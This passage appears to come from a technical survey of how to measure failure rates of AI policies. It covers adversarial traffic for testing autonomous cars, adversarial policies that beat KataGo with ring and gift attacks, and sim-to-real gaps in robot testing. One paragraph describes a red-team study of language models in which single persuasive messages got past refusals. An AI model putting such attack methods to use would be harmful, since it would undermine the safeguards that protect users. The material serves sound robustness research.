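On-policy training, in which B is the current proposal Q, is a poor choice here, although it is the usual one. To estimate the sum precisely, B should be proportional to the terms being added, f(τ)P(τ)²/Q(τ), so it should give more weight to the crashes that Q undersamples. Suppose two kinds of crash are equally likely in normal traffic, but Q produces the first in one run in ten and the second in one run in a million. The best B would produce the second kind 100,000 times as often as the first. On-policy training almost never produces the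 second kind, and when it does, the large penalty can push the network to make such crashes even rarer.

In the experiment, the crash rate rose sharply during on-policy training, which looked like success, but the estimate from the resulting proposal was below the true crash rate. Like the cross-entropy method, on-policy training can produce a proposal that misses a failure region. Feng and colleagues instead collected all training data from one fixed distribution, in which the dangerous car makes its hostile move with probability 0.01 at each critical moment. The estimate then agreed with direct simulation.

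### From 190 million tests to 91,000

The main experiment simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The tested policy crashed in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of runs in hostile traffic and 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of runs in normal traffic, so the average crash in hostile traffic had a weight of about 1/20,000.

Feng and colleagues set a target precision of plus or minus 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. They report that direct simulation would need 1.9 × 10⁸ tests to reach it, and that their method needed 9.1 × 10⁴ on average. The first figure is easy to check with the formula Kalra and Paddock use for miles:

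n = (z/δ)² / p = (1.645/0.3)² / (1.58 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸

Here z is the normal quantile for 90 per cent confidence and δ is the margin of error as a share of the estimate. The numerator, about 30, is the number of crashes a direct simulation has to observe.

At the crash rate in hostile traffic, 91,000 tests contain about 290 crashes, but because the crashes are weighted unequally, they give only the precision of 30 equally weighted ones. With equal weights, about 9,000 tests would have been enough. The method still used about 2,100 times fewer tests than direct simulation. That comparison excludes the runs used for training, but the same hostile traffic also worked for a second driving policy without retraining, so the same training runs can serve several evaluations.

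The saving shrinks on longer drives, perhaps because they contain more critical moments, which make the weights more uneven. On a three-lane highway, it fell from a factor of 2,300 for 400-metre drives to 940 for 25-kilometre drives, the length of a typical one-way commute. At a busy German roundabout, it was about 2,400.

To check their estimate for bias, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in normal traffic. At their reported crash rate, these tests contained about 37 crashes, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 27 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The check would detect an estimate that was half the true rate but could miss one that was 15 per cent too low. It is weaker for individual types of crash, because each type accounts for only some of the 37.

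Adversarial traffic does not help find crashes that the criticality measure cannot predict, such as a swerve into a barrier when no other car is close. If one drive in 10 million ends in such a crash, 91,000 tests have less than a 1 per cent chance of including one.

### A real car in simulated traffic

The saving makes it possible to test a real car. Feng and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a 4-kilometre highway loop in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track in Ann Arbor. The Lincoln was the only real vehicle in the traffic. A computer simulated the others and sent their positions to the car by radio, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds, and the car sent back its own position. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) calls this a mixed-reality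 environment. Collisions happen only in the simulation, so a test can include as many as it requires.

The estimates reached the 30 per cent margin after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Direct testing would have needed 25 million tests on the highway loop and 21 million at Mcity. For 117 tests to be enough, at least about a fifth of them must have ended in a simulated crash.

These reductions in testing, by factors of more than 100,000, are much larger than in the simulations because Feng and colleagues used a simpler model of how drivers follow each other and change lanes. They expected the detailed model to require around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The car received the other cars' positions directly, so the tests covered its decisions and physical handling but not its ability to detect traffic with its sensors.

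### Fourteen driving skills

In October 2026 the Michigan group published a complete assessment procedure that outside testers can use without knowing how the car's software works. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving licence examination, and a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate in traffic.

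Each competency is a situation with a few adjustable parameters. For a car cutting in, these are its distance and relative speed when the manoeuvre starts. The testers calculate how hard the tested car must brake to avoid a collision, and compare this with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cases. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and choose more hard cases than easy ones. They run each case three times, and the car fails the competency if it collides even once.

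In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues apply both tests to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the software. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies in simulation: cars cutting in, following another car, a car drifting over from the next lane, pedestrians at a crosswalk, a stopped car partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights. It failed these eight:

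| Situation | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into its lane | 51 | 71% |
| Oncoming car turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Car entering a roundabout in front of it | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Car turning right into its path | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

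The testers deliberately chose difficult cases, so these percentages are not crash rates. A system could also pass a test while leaving uncomfortably little room, as Autoware.Universe did in about half of its runs with cars drifting over from the next lane.

Liu and colleagues attach 95 per cent confidence to a pass. That figure assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and it treats a wider range of cases as similar in easy situations than in hard ones. Without this assumption, 36 random cases without a collision would leave an upper bound of 8 per cent on the share of cases the car fails. The assumption resembles the one behind Arief and colleagues' upper bound, and a learned policy can violate it in the same way.

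The group also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 on two competencies at the track. Robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path, and the Tesla had to detect them with its own cameras. It passed all ten cases, while Autoware.Universe had failed both competencies in simulation. Ten cases are too few, though, to estimate the Tesla's failure rate with much precision.

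### A thousand times the human crash rate

For the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity, past traffic lights and through three roundabouts. Liu and colleagues call the hostile traffic a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment. At each critical moment, it scores every action u of every nearby car:

V(u) = P(u | s) · P(crash | s, u)

The first factor is how likely a human driver is to take the action in state s, and the second is how likely a crash would then be. The car with the highest total score becomes the adversary. In the text, the adversary's new behaviour is a mixture of normal driving and actions drawn in proportion to V. Including normal driving makes this a defensive mixture, so actions with a score of zero remain possible. The printed equation omits normal driving and gives the mixing share as 3,000, which cannot be a proportion.

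The testers cannot know the second factor for the car under test, so they estimate it with a model of a human driver. The traffic therefore concentrates on situations where a human would be likely to crash. This helps less when testing a driving system whose weaknesses differ from a human's.

Liu and colleagues estimate that Autoware.Universe crashes 3.01 × 10⁻³ times per mile, or once every 330 miles. The average human driver crashes about 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, about a thousandth as often. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, about 10,000 miles of normal simulated traffic would be enough to measure a crash rate as high as Autoware.Universe's to within 30 per cent. The result is therefore useful for assessing Autoware.Universe, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works for a car that rarely crashes.

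The laps also revealed faults that the prepared cases had missed. At one roundabout, Autoware.Universe planned a new path when another car edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position, and the developers fixed it after the group reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection to let a crossing car pass, because its predictions did not account for the other car's red light. Many of the crashes happened because Autoware.Universe did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way.

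As in the 2023 track tests, the software received the true positions of all other road users. Its crash rate therefore excludes crashes caused by failures to detect them, and the rate for the complete system could be higher.

### How independent is the match with human crashes?

The comparison with human drivers depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. As evidence of its realism, Liu and colleagues report that simulated humans crash 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile at Mcity, compared with 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in five years of Michigan crash records. The method in Part I makes this agreement closer to a fit than a prediction, so the 2 per cent difference is less impressive than it would otherwise be.

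Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to show how often people cause them. Liu and colleagues therefore add human error to the model. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The group then adjusts the probabilities of the various errors until the simulated crashes match real statistics. If error i has its probability multiplied by Iᵢ, the predicted frequency of crash type k is

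R̂ₖ = Σ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ

where Aₖᵢ is how much error i contributes to crashes of type k. A program chooses the multipliers, between 0.5 and 2, that minimise the total difference from the real frequencies Rₖ. The group then reruns the simulation and repeats the adjustment until the results settle.

If the Rₖ are crashes per mile, matching every type also matches the total, so the agreement between 2.93 and 3.00 mainly shows that the fitting worked. If they are each type's share of all crashes, the total is a somewhat more independent check. A proper test would fit the errors to records from some years or cities and then predict the crash rate in others.

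The simulation also reproduces how crashes in Ann Arbor divide between kinds of road layout, which is better evidence because the fitting procedure does not target that split directly. But even a perfect match for human drivers would not show that the simulated traffic reacts realistically to a car like Autoware.Universe. A car that stops in the middle of an intersection for no visible reason creates situations that are rare in recordings of human drivers. Human crash statistics therefore hardly test the part of the model that determines whether the driver behind brakes in time.

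### Unbiased relative to the model

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that, on average, the estimates equal those from the naturalistic traffic model. Importance sampling guarantees no more than this, because the numerator of every importance weight is a probability from that model. If real drivers run red lights twice as often as simulated ones, every crash that begins with a driver running a red light gets half the weight it should, however many runs the tester makes. If the model gives a manoeuvre a probability of zero, crashes caused by that manoeuvre add nothing to the estimated crash rate.

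The two assessments of Autoware at Mcity suggest that a measured crash rate can depend heavily on the traffic model. The 2023 experiment would have needed 21 million direct tests, which, by the sample-size formula, corresponds to about 1.4 crashes per million laps in normal traffic. The 2026 assessment found about 3,000 crashes per million miles, roughly 2,000 times the first rate if a lap is about a mile long. The software and the route had also changed, so the traffic model may not account for all of the difference. Still, a crash rate for Autoware at Mcity means little unless the tester also specifies the traffic.

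For Autoware.Universe, a rough calculation can replace a general bound on the simulator gap. Not all human crashes are reported, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would double the human rate. Even with that doubling, and if the simulated traffic made Autoware.Universe crash ten times too often, its true rate would still be about 50 times the human one. But a system with a simulated crash rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers would be no safer than they are if its true rate were just 25 per cent above the simulated one.

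## KataGo: opponents trained to defeat a strong policy

The driving tests had a nominal model because most drivers behave in recognisable ways and few try to cause a crash. A board-game program has no obvious nominal model, because its opponent can choose any legal move and look for moves that work against that program in particular. The best Go programs play far above human level, yet researchers have trained opponents that beat one of them, KataGo, almost every time, even though these opponents lose to human amateurs.

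### A frozen victim

The method comes from work on simulated sports by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019). In *Adversarial Policies*, they trained an opponent, called the adversary, to beat an existing robot policy, called the victim. Another group had trained the victims for two-player contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, using self-play, in which a policy plays against earlier versions of its opponent.

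The victim's weights stay fixed, as they usually would in a finished product. For the adversary, the victim is then just another part of the environment:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the adversary's action, π(b | s) is the probability that the victim takes action b in state s, and T is the transition model of the game. This turns a two-player game into an ordinary decision problem, which the adversary can solve by reinforcement learning without access to the victim's weights. The adversary gets a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw. Unlike in adaptive stress testing, the reward does not depend on how likely the moves are.

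The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker won 47 per cent of games, while the adversary won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, so the adversary had been winning because of what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, so seeing something unfamiliar was not enough to make the runner lose.

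Retraining the runner against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 per cent. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping it. The attack failed against two of the three humanoid sumo wrestlers, where the adversary won less often than ordinary opponents did.

### KataGo's blind spot

The simulated robots were not very skilled, and a much stronger policy might not have had such weaknesses. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is a harder target. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game could continue. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game, according to The Korea Times' *Humans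 strike back* (2026). Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, puts this advantage at 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that humans cannot beat AI in an even game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its weights. Their tree search used the network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo, because an adversary that loses every game learns little, and then moved on to stronger versions with more search.

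The first adversary exploited a technicality in the scoring rules for computer Go by tricking KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games after training with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the corrected program. This took 2,223 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute by their estimate. It also beat KataGo without the added rule:

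| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The exact 95 per cent intervals for the last two rows are about 69 to 91 per cent and 58 to 84 per cent, so the difference between them could be chance, but the fall from 97 per cent is real.

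The adversary wins by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. A human amateur would avoid the loss by first capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring.

A single rating can't describe the strength of such an opponent. The Elo system gives each player one number, and a player rated d points higher is expected to win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 97 per cent win rate against KataGo would put the adversary about 600 points above it, but amateurs beat the adversary.

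### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an ordinary player of its strength would probably win almost none.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, learned it from the adversary's game records. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. Other players have since exploited the same weakness in several other leading programs.

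### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer lightvector had explained that an early repair was incomplete because the network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the capture, so an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier.

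Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the training on ring positions that KataGo's developers had continued and expanded. The second alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the updated KataGo, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

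| Defence | New attack | Attack's win rate (victim's visits) | Attack compute as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, continuing the series | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
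| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. All the other attacks in the table use rings, which differ in size, shape and what is inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo did not generalise from one kind of ring to the next.

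The nine-round defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the defended version in 66 per cent of games. The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely encounter the positions it misjudges.

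Later work has not settled whether a better network can solve the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, this reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But these games came from an existing adversary, and KataGo's earlier defences also worked well against existing adversaries but not against newly trained ones.

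KataGo began switching its training games to transformer networks in August 2026. Its published ratings come from games between its own networks, so they are poor evidence of whether the ring attack still works. A proper test would require training an adversary against the new networks.

### Average case and worst case

A win rate of 97 per cent for the adversary does not mean that KataGo loses 97 per cent of its games. Let q be the share of games in which the opponent uses the attack, w the attack's win rate, and p₀ the failure rate in all other games. The overall failure rate is

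p = (1 − q) p₀ + q w

Suppose p₀ is one in 10,000 and w is 0.97. If nobody uses the attack, p is one in 10,000. If one opponent in 1,000 uses it, p is about 1.07 in 1,000, more than ten times as high. Testing against the adversary measures w, but it does not measure q or how often ring positions cause trouble when nobody is aiming for them.

It is hard to estimate q from past games because it can change as soon as someone finds a weakness. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either weakness before they did. Once they published the games, anyone could learn the ring attack. The attack keeps working as long as the policy stays the same, whereas a failure caused by an unlucky combination of disturbances may never recur.

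The average failure rate p₀ is therefore more useful for a policy that nobody is trying to defeat, such as ACAS X. If people can gain by making a policy fail, and can try as often as they like, w matters more. For a policy in between, such as a driving system that pedestrians may learn to exploit, a tester needs both numbers and a range of plausible values for q.

A worst-case result is informative only if the adversary has to behave sensibly. Any legal win in Go exposes a mistake by a strong program, but in a cooperative task an adversary can ruin the result by refusing to do its share. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that ordinary adversaries reduced every tested policy's score to zero this way. An adversary trained with a method designed to prevent such sabotage found a real weakness in one policy, which scored 240 with its usual partner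 but 4.6 with the adversary. The policy relied on the two players always moving around each other clockwise.

### When an attack fails

A policy's worst-case failure rate is the highest win rate that any adversary could achieve against it. If w(α) is the win rate of adversary α, then for any particular adversary α₁

max over α of w(α) ≥ w(α₁)

A successful attack therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's worst-case failure rate. If the attack fails, the bound is close to zero, so the worst-case rate could still have any value.

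The original adversary lost all 50 games against the repaired KataGo. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its win rate is 6 per cent, but this applies only to that adversary and to KataGo at 32 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games even though KataGo searched 128 times as much.

The nine-round defence shows the same thing. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of games, and further training did not improve this. The other adversary won 59 per cent against the same program, so a tester with only the first result might have wrongly called the program robust. Three of the earlier adversaries had also done poorly against the versions they were trained to beat. Tseng and colleagues think those three adversaries' training had got stuck, because the ninth adversary beat every version.

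An upper bound would need a proof that covers every opponent, like the proofs for small ACAS Xu networks. Such a proof is far from feasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions.

Once an adversary has found one weakness that works, training also does little to make it search for a second. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains language models to attack and defend against each other, reports that attackers can collapse onto a narrow set of strategies. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative to training a single opponent. The method, called MADRID, searches for a varied set of situations in which a policy does badly.

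### Measuring attack effort

An attack's result is more informative if the tester also reports how much effort the attack took. Tseng and colleagues define training-compute robustness as the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games while using no more compute per move than the victim. The compute used to train any successful adversary is an upper bound on this quantity. For a win rate of 50 per cent, the quantity is at most the compute used to train the victim, because repeating the victim's training would produce an equally strong player.

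The percentages in the table depend on what the tester counts. Wang and colleagues put their ring attack at 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10 per cent because they estimate KataGo's training compute to be higher. The transformer attack used 467 per cent of its victim's compute only because that figure includes training the original adversary, from which the attack's own training started. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73 per cent of the victim's 563. For the attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo, the total was 9 per cent, but the additional training took 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7 per cent.

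The total is the compute an attacker would need to start from scratch, while the additional compute is what an attacker who already has an earlier adversary would need. The second figure is more realistic once an attack is public. A tester should report both, along with the attacker's access, the victim's search per move, the number of games and any failed training runs. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a low win rate reflects a robust policy or an attack that got too little effort.

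A tester can also compare versions of a policy by running the same attacks on each. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) does this for language models and separates attacks that take little effort from those that take a lot. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of a high-effort tree search rose from 5.0 to 8.8 per cent, largely because the newer model refused fewer requests. The success rate of a single persuasive message, the lowest-effort attack in the study, rose from 0.4 to 7.6 per cent, so an attacker could do almost as well against Fable 5.1 with one message as with a full search.

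## Robot policies: how far a simulated failure rate carries over to hardware

A robot's simulator only approximates friction, contact and camera images, whereas KataGo plays by exactly the same rules in testing and in use. A robot policy's simulated failure rate can therefore be wrong even if nobody tries to make the policy fail.

### How model error limits a simulated failure rate

The total variation distance between two probability models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that, for every state and action, the simulator's transition probabilities are within ε of the real ones by this measure. Now imagine running the simulator and the real robot side by side from the same start. Their random outcomes can be matched so that both reach the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. Over T steps, the chance that they ever separate is at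 most Tε. If they never separate, they either both fail or both succeed. With p for the simulated failure probability and p′ for the real one, this gives

|p′ − p| ≤ Tε

If the simulated failure probability p is 10⁻⁷ and T = 100, an ε of 10⁻⁶ allows a real failure probability p′ of about 10⁻⁴, or 1,000 times p. The bound is of little use until ε is near 10⁻⁹, and even then p′ could be twice p.

Most simulator errors change the failure rate by less than the bound allows, but the bound cannot be much tighter without further assumptions. If the real robot has an extra chance ε at every step of tripping over a cable that the simulator leaves out, p′ is almost exactly p + Tε. Checking the simulator this accurately is also no easier than testing the policy on the robot. By the rule of three, ruling out such an event at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per step takes three billion real steps without one. That is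 30 million runs of 100 steps, and the same number of failure-free runs would show directly that p′ is below 10⁻⁷.

Relative entropy gives a bound that depends on p. It is the average, over real trajectories, of the logarithm of how much more likely each one is in reality than in the simulator:

D = E[ln(P_real(τ) / P_sim(τ))]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Sorting trajectories into failures and successes discards information, so it can only reduce the divergence. Therefore

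p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

If p is 10⁻⁶ and D is 0.01 nats, the largest p′ that satisfies this is about 1.6 × 10⁻³. In the worst case, reality matches the simulator except that every failing trajectory is about 1,600 times as likely. A tester who ran the real robot 100 times would then have an 85 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If something that is impossible in the simulator can happen in reality, D is infinite and there is no bound on p′.

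Parameter sweeps usually give more reassuring results than the bound. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by a normally distributed amount at each of 100 steps, and fails if its total drift in one direction exceeds 4.75 times the total's standard deviation. Its failure probability is about 10⁻⁶. A constant bias in that direction of 1.4 per cent of one step's standard deviation doubles this probability, so a tester who sweeps the bias up to that value will report a factor of 2. The same bias adds up to a divergence of 0.01 nats over the run, for which the bound allows a factor of 1,600. The bound is larger because it covers every error with that divergence, including the cable, while the sweep covers only the error the tester chose to vary.

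### A four-legged robot that fails once in 2,800 runs

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates a failure rate low enough for these bounds to matter, for a walking policy tested on the four-legged Go2 robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The disturbances are bumps and hollows in the ground, with 10,000 combinations of position, radius and height. A run fails if the robot falls, hits the ground hard with its body or thigh, gets stuck, or does not reach the end of the terrain within 30 steps.

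The original policy failed with probability 3.58 × 10⁻⁴, so direct sampling would need about 2,800 rollouts per failure. He and colleagues used importance sampling instead. A small neural network scores how risky each piece of terrain would be at that moment. If any score is high enough, the proposal favours the risky pieces but still spreads 1 per cent of the probability evenly over all 10,000 pieces, which makes it a defensive mixture. At least 681 of about 120,000 rollouts failed, compared with about 43 expected from direct sampling, though the 681 failures have unequal weights.

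After further training on risky terrain, the estimate fell to 1.47 × 10⁻⁴. Nearly half of that reduction came from changing when the robot switches between its original and retrained policies.

He et al. did not test the Go2 policy on a real robot. If MuJoCo's transition probabilities were wrong by one in 10,000 at each of the 30 steps, the real failure rate could be up to 3.4 × 10⁻³, more than nine times the estimate for the original policy. The reported improvement is much smaller than that possible error.

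He and colleagues ran their hardware test with a different policy on a different robot, an AgileX Piper arm that puts a banana on a plate. They drew 50 starting positions from a proposal distribution that favoured risky ones, then reweighted the results. This avoids the simulator gap because the trials use real physics and the weights correct only for the choice of starting positions. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 6.2 to 16.7) to 3.7 per cent (1.3 to 6.6). However, the effective sample size after weighting was only 12.4. The intervals were also calculated by resampling the observed trials, so they cannot account for a heavily weighted kind of failure that did not occur in those trials. The test provides some evidence for the training method but no evidence about the Go2's failure rate.

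### Right order, wrong rates

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) directly compares simulated and real success rates for robot arms that handle objects. The researchers built a set of test environments called SIMPLER. They adjusted the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements closely, placed photographs of the real scene behind it, and copied real textures onto the objects. They then used these environments to run policies trained on real robots.

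Li and colleagues measured agreement between simulated and real success rates in two ways. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. For the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), they took each policy, found the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy the simulation misranked against it, and averaged these gaps over the policies. On three kinds of task with six policies, the average correlation was 0.92 and the MMRV was 0.056. The whole study covered about 1,500 evaluation episodes.

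Neither the correlation nor the MMRV shows whether simulated success rates match the real ones. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a perfect correlation and an MMRV of zero. On drawer tasks, success rates under SIMPLER's best settings differed from the real ones by an average of 14 percentage points. One policy never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded in 29 per cent of runs after Li and colleagues recoloured the arm. They say they aimed to compare policies, not to reproduce real success rates.

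A simulator's published correlation with real results may not hold for a new robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on nine tasks with five newer policies, using 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated runs. The average correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. The SIMPLER figure does not contradict the original SIMPLER study, which used different tasks and a different robot. With only five policies, a single correlation of 0.79 has a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.99.

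*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) gives the clearest figures on absolute failure rates. Hickok built a simulated copy of a low-cost robot arm and ran five systems in 45 arrangements of objects, once in simulation and once on the real arm. None had trained on real data from this setup. Four are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The fifth is a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which writes code to move the arm and uses Galaxea 0.5, one of the other four, for grasping.

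| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. The simulated success rates are 9 to 31 percentage points higher than the real ones. The best system fails 36 per cent of the time on hardware, more than twice the 16 per cent in simulation.

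A simulator can rank policies correctly if its errors affect them all in a similar way, or if the gaps between policies are larger than the errors. Hickok's systems span 60 points in simulation, so errors of up to 31 points left the order intact. But some policies with adjacent ranks are too close to order even on hardware. π0.5 succeeded in eight real runs and MolmoAct2 in seven, so one different outcome could have made them equal.

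One cause of the gap was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm knocked it out of place more easily. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. Varying friction and lighting in the simulator would not have revealed this problem.

Hickok suggests reading simulated success rates as upper bounds on real performance. That fits his data, where 57 runs succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm, but simulators can also be too pessimistic. The policies in all of these studies fail often enough that a few dozen real trials can measure their failure rates, so the studies offer no direct evidence on whether a simulator can predict a failure rate like the Go2's.

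### Learned world models as test environments

A physics simulator needs a three-dimensional model of every object. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after a given movement. The policy chooses its next movement from the predicted images, and the cycle repeats.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team adapted its video generator, Veo 2, to simulate robot trials. Each simulated trial started from real images from four cameras and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot in the video had succeeded. The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials, which covered eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low.

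The team also edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, toys or unfamiliar objects, then rebuilt the same scenes with real props. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Unfamiliar objects reduced success the most in both the predictions and the real trials.

Edited images also make falsification safer. In one generated video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. The real robot did the same when the team repeated the scene with props. A wrong failure rate matters less here, because testers can confirm each failure on hardware. But the world model sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, and testers can't learn about failures it never generates.

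Some world models rarely predict failure. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the movements in successful recordings and ran the altered versions to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a published world model scored 79 per cent of 484 failing runs as successes. Its scores distinguished failures from successes no better than chance. Xu and colleagues point out that a recording shows the result of only one action in each situation, so a network can fit its training data without learning what a different action would have done. The simulator in Singh's audit had a similar problem, because its training data contained no falls.

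Xu and colleagues then trained the model further on the altered runs, both failed and successful, and the share of failures it scored as successes fell to 30 per cent. On a physical arm, a comparison model trained further only on successful recordings predicted a success-like outcome for 27 of 30 failing runs, compared with 10 of 30 for one repaired model.

A lower share of failures scored as successes does not always mean a better model. On another set of tasks, the repaired model scored only 2.5 per cent of failures as successes, but it also scored 99 per cent of successes as failures. A tester therefore has to check both kinds of error. Even a model that predicts outcomes correctly may not show what needs fixing. *WorldFailBench* (2026) reports that, across seven world models, agreement on outcomes did not ensure that the models showed how a policy fails or under which conditions it starts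 to fail.

### What 50 hardware trials can show

Suppose a team tests policies A and B once in each of 50 real situations. A fails 15 times and B fails 5 times. The exact 95 per cent confidence intervals for their failure probabilities are 18 to 45 per cent for A and 3 to 22 per cent for B.

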